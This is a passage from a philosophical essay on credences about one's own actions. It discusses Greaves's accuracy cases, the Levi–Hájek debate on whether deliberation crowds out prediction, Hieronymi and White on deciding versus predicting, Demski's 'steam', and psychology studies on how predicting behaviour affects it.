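In 2013, the philosopher Hilary Greaves worked out the consequences of Velleman's first aim. Her agents choose credences the way an expected-utility agent chooses acts, but they value only accuracy. Three of her cases have simple belief maps.

In Leap, Bob is about to jump over a chasm, and his chance of reaching the other side equals his credence that he will. In Promotion, Alice's insecure boss prefers diffident employees, so her chance of promotion is 1 minus her credence that she will get it.

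In the Imps case, Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Other children, say ten, are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. If her credence that the child in front of her is there is x, the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − x/2. Emily must choose x and her credences about whether the ten will come out.

Suppose that we measure inaccuracy by the squared difference between each credence and the truth (1 or 0). Bob's average error is x(1 − x), which is zero if he is certain of success or certain of failure. Alice's is

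(1 − x)(1 − x)² + x · x² = 1 − 3x + 3x²,

which is lowest at x = 1/2. If Emily believes her eyes, the other children come out with probability 1/2, so she can do no better than a credence of 1/2 in each, for a total error of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she becomes certain that the child in front of her doesn't exist, she has an error of 1 on that child, but she can be certain, correctly, that the other ten will come out. Her total error is then only 1.

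| Case | Correct credences (fixed points) | Most accurate credences |
|---|---|---|
| Leap | Any | 0 or 1 |
| Promotion | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Imps | 1 for the child in view, 1/2 for each of the others | 0 for the child in view, 1 for each of the others |

Greaves compared several theories of how to choose credences. The evidential theory ranks credences by the accuracy an agent should expect given that she has them, and the causal theory ranks them by the accuracy that adopting them would bring about. A deliberational theory adds to the causal theory the requirement that a credence still look best once the agent takes into account that she holds it, much as in Skyrms's and Arntzenius's accounts of deliberation. In all three cases above, the credence causes the chance and the agent knows exactly how, so the three theories permit the same credences, which are listed in the last column.

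The theories can disagree when a credence is only a symptom of the fact it concerns. Another of Greaves's characters, Dave, wonders whether he is arrogant. Arrogant people tend not to think they are, so a person with credence x in his own arrogance is arrogant with probability 1 − x, but changing x wouldn't change his character. The evidential theory permits only a credence of 1/2. If Dave's present credence is 0.2, the causal theory takes it as given and requires him to keep it, although having that credence is evidence that he is probably arrogant. Under the deliberational theory, he must take that evidence into account, and he can stop revising his credence only at 1/2.

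Greaves thought that a version of the causal theory handled most of her cases well, but that none of the theories gave an acceptable answer in Imps. It seems plainly irrational for Emily to deny that there is a child in front of her just to be right about ten others. Demski's epistemic constraint rules this out, because the child is there whatever Emily believes, so believing otherwise is never a fixed point.

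In Leap, the constraint excludes nothing, and accuracy narrows the choice to two credences. Bob is equally accurate whether he is certain that he will land safely or certain that he will fall. He has a reason to prefer the first because he wants to live, but that reason is practical and doesn't concern accuracy. The two kinds of reason can also conflict. With a copying actuator, the man fleeing Death in Damascus did best with a credence of 0.475 that he would go to Aleppo. If he had cared only about predicting his act accurately, he would have made himself certain of one city, and Death would have been waiting there.

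### Can a deliberating agent have such credences?

Everything so far assumes that an agent can have a credence about an act while still deciding whether to do it. Wolfgang Spohn wrote in 1977 that "probably anyone will find it absurd" to have probabilities for things under one's own control. Isaac Levi summed up the same view in the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction.

The best argument that deliberation crowds out prediction concerns betting. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) presents it roughly as follows. A diner prefers red wine to white but hasn't chosen yet. Someone offers her a ticket that pays $10 if she drinks red. She should be willing to pay any price up to $10, because she can buy the ticket, order the wine she prefers anyway and collect the money. If the price she will pay reveals her credence, then she is certain that she will order red. But on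 Levi's view, someone who is certain that she won't order white no longer has white as an option.

The same reasoning applies to any choice in which some options are worse than others. A rational agent would be certain of avoiding every inferior option, so the only options open to her would be those she ought to take. Principles of rational choice would then never rule out an option that was open to her. Levi would rather give up the credences than accept this.

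Levi allows that a deliberating agent might have such credences without contradiction, but thinks they would serve no purpose, because she couldn't use them to calculate what her options are worth. He is right about the walker with her umbrella but not about the man in Damascus, who can't work out how dangerous either city is without considering how likely he is to go there.

Levi was answering Wlodek Rabinowicz, who had questioned the betting argument in *Does Practical deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002). According to Rabinowicz, what the diner would pay for the ticket when she buys it together with the wine doesn't show how likely she thinks she is to order red. If she has the slightest doubt that she will go through with ordering red, she may well refuse to pay $10 for a ticket that pays at most $10. Levi replied that if she has such a doubt, she doesn't fully control the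 option "buy the ticket and drink red".

The argument seems to show less than Levi wants. A bet is a poor measure of belief when the bettor can influence the result, just as an accuracy score is a poor incentive for a forecaster whose report influences the event. As Fernandes points out, this is a limitation of the measurement, and the diner might still have a credence that the bet fails to detect.

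Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, defends act credences by arguing that an agent's beliefs about what she is about to do are so closely tied to the causes of her act that she can create new evidence by forming them. He argues that this evidence outweighs any earlier correlation between her acts and the state of the world.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek answered Spohn's remark about absurdity with "I don't." The paper's most forceful objection is that gaps in a person's credences cause problems and tend to spread. Suppose that at noon the diner thinks she is as likely to have red wine as white. If Levi is right, this credence must vanish at seven when she opens the menu, and a new one must appear when she has chosen. Neither change is a response to evidence, though on the usual view only evidence should change a credence. She also couldn't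 judge, with the menu in her hand, that she is more likely to have red wine than a shot of petrol.

If a person has no credence about what she will choose, the gap spreads to whatever she knows depends on her choice. Hájek imagines deciding between holidays in Italy and Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence about going to Iraq, he can't have one about whether his wife will worry. He also can't have one about what his twin will do, if he believes the twin always chooses as he does. Suppose somebody also offers him a free ticket that pays a million dollars if he goes to Italy. He should obviously take it, but the ticket's expected utility is undefined if he has no probability for going to Italy.

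Levi and Spohn can accept all of this, but only by giving something up. Even so, Hájek's case that these credences are legitimate is much stronger than Levi's case that they are not. Only a narrower part of Levi's view survives, namely that a credence about one's own act is no reason to perform it.

### Whether one will and whether to

In *Prediction and Decision* (2026), Pamela Hieronymi makes a similar distinction without giving up the credences. She separates predicting from deciding by the question a person answers. A tennis player may predict that she will lose a match because her opponent is better, or decide to lose it because she has reasons to throw it. Either way, she expects to lose. When she predicts, she relies on evidence to answer the question of whether she will lose, which she could equally ask about anyone else. When she decides, she answers the question of whether to lose,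 relying on what she thinks counts in favour of losing.

To show that prediction can't replace decision, Hieronymi imagines a volunteer in a psychology experiment. Neuroscientists have put a chip in her brain that can control her thoughts, and they tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime. She believes them and so predicts that she will go, but her prediction doesn't make her walk. If the neuroscientists only move her legs, she isn't walking intentionally. To make her walk intentionally, they must make her decide to walk, and she will then do so for reasons such as the fresh air, not because of the evidence that she will.

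This is a serious problem for the self-prediction rule as an account of human action. If a person came to have a high credence, for whatever reason, that she would walk, and a device then moved her legs with that probability, she would be like the volunteer whose legs the neuroscientists control. Her prediction would be correct and would help cause her to walk, but she wouldn't have decided anything.

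The best-fixed-point rule does better on this test. An agent that follows it adopts a high credence in walking because walking has the highest expected utility, so it relies on what counts in favour of walking. By Hieronymi's standard it has answered the question of whether to walk, even though its answer is a credence. If that is right, the agent makes its decision when it compares its fixed points, and the actuator only carries out the result.

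Hieronymi also rejects the idea that a person must forget or ignore her predictions when she decides. Suppose someone has trouble keeping up her morning walks and pays the neuroscientists to make her decide to walk at 7:30 every day. One cold morning she decides at seven to stay on the couch. She remains confident that the neuroscientists will change her mind, and at 7:30 she thinks she may as well go. She need not lose that confidence at the moment she decides. Similarly, a close friend may tell a person that she will adopt a child, and she may believe it before she sees the reasons as the friend expects her to. If she then decides to adopt, she can reflect that her friend knows her well.

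According to Hieronymi, whether deciding is pointless depends on whether a decision would make a difference, not on certainty. A person with a 30% chance of a genetic illness is uncertain whether she will get it, but if nothing she does affects the chance, she has nothing to decide. Someone who is certain that she will accept a job offer still has to decide to accept it, and she is certain partly because she is certain that she will decide to. This also answers Levi's worry about the diner. She can be certain that she will order red wine and still have white as an option, because what she drinks depends on what she orders.

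### Predicting one's own bad decisions

The view that a decision is a belief about what one will do runs into trouble when a person expects to decide badly. White's *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a friend who has come into some money and says that he will gamble it away. He agrees that spending it on repairs would be better, but insists that he is only predicting that he will gamble, not recommending it, and that anyone who knows him would say the same. White thinks that something is wrong with this attitude, because the friend speculates about his own conduct as if it were not up to him.

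It is sometimes reasonable for people to plan around their weaknesses. A professor who knows that he always procrastinates does better to decline a book review than to accept it and never write it. Hieronymi discusses two more of White's examples, about Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. In one, Pierre tells a friend's secret now because he expects to let it out eventually anyway, and telling it now will make him popular. In the other, he tells it now because he expects that otherwise he would let it out later, when it would harm his friend far more. Pierre makes the same prediction in both cases, but he uses his weakness as an opportunity only in the first. White proposes a rule against this kind of opportunism. In Hieronymi's version, a person planning around a bad decision should still be guided by the reasons she would want to act on if she could rely on herself.

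The belief map helps distinguish the gambler from the professor. If the gambler would keep his money once he expected to keep it, keeping it is also a fixed point, and his reputation gives him no reason to adopt the worse fixed point, gambling. If he would gamble however firmly he expected not to, the only correct belief is that he will gamble, and he should give the money to someone else to look after. He may find it hard to tell which case he is in, because his record would look the same in both.

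### Procrastination and steam

Demski's *Steam*, an informal post that grew out of a discussion with Sahil Kulshrestha, describes credences in one's own acts as a kind of motivation. It uses "steam" for the energy or willpower behind a plan. In the simplest version, a plan's steam is the agent's credence that it will carry the plan out. Each time someone resists eating cookies, she gives herself evidence that she is a person who resists cookies, and her credence that she will resist next time rises.

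Even an agent with plenty of ability can do badly if it lacks such credence. Demski imagines an agent that is good at puzzles but doesn't think it is. It avoids puzzles, gives up on them early because it sees no point in further effort, and plans for failure. If it notices this about itself, it becomes even more confident that it is bad at puzzles. For most purposes, Demski says, it is bad at them. The same problem can arise one level up, when an agent knows it is good at puzzles but doesn't know that it knows. It will expect its future self to avoid them and will plan accordingly.

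Too much confidence can also stop an agent from acting. If someone is certain that she will write a letter eventually, she can safely put it off today, and since the same reasoning works tomorrow, she may never write it. Suppose that writing the letter today is worth 9 to her and putting it off is worth 10c, where c is her credence that she will write it later. If c stays at 1, she postpones the letter forever, and her belief that she will write it is false. If c falls by 5% with each delay, putting it off is worth 10 on the first day, 9.5 on the second, 9.03 on the third and 8.57 on the fourth, so she writes it on the fourth day. Demski argues more generally that losing steam helps an agent get things done, because the agent can't count on unlimited future willingness.

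This agent chooses today's act by expected utility and uses its credence only to predict its later self, so it doesn't follow the self-prediction rule. Demski also considers treating steam as the force that changes an agent's credences about its acts, like the bias towards success in active inference, but presents the whole idea as speculative.

### Asking people what they will do

Psychologists have tested whether predicting an act makes people more likely to perform it. In an experiment that Steven Sherman published in 1980, callers asked some people whether they would spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity if asked. About 48% predicted that they would. When a different caller later made the request, about 31% agreed, compared with about 4% of people who had received only the request. So people greatly overestimated their generosity, but making the prediction brought their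 behaviour much closer to it.

Later studies suggest a far smaller effect. In 2016, Chantelle Wood and colleagues combined 116 published tests and found that asking people about their intentions or expected behaviour changed what they did by 0.24 standard deviations on average. In 2015, Angela Rodrigues and colleagues found an average effect of 0.09 standard deviations across 41 studies of health-related behaviour.

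The effect has been unreliable in experiments on voting. In 1987, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues reported that about 87% of students who had predicted whether they would vote went on to do so, compared with about 62% of those who hadn't. Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich repeated the experiment with a larger sample in 2003 and found no such increase.

Even Sherman's result falls well short of what a copying actuator would do. If we treat the 48% as a forecast that raised the rate of volunteering from 4% to 31%, it closed about three fifths of the gap between 4% and 48%. The forecast was still wrong, and with this much influence the only correct forecast would have been 4%. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of belief. Someone who tells a caller that she would volunteer may later agree to do it to stay consistent with what she said, even if she never expected to.

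In an experiment published in 2010, David Nickerson and Todd Rogers studied 287,228 people before an American primary election. Calls that only asked people whether they expected to vote had no significant effect on turnout. Calls that also asked when they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand raised turnout by about 4 percentage points among the people reached.
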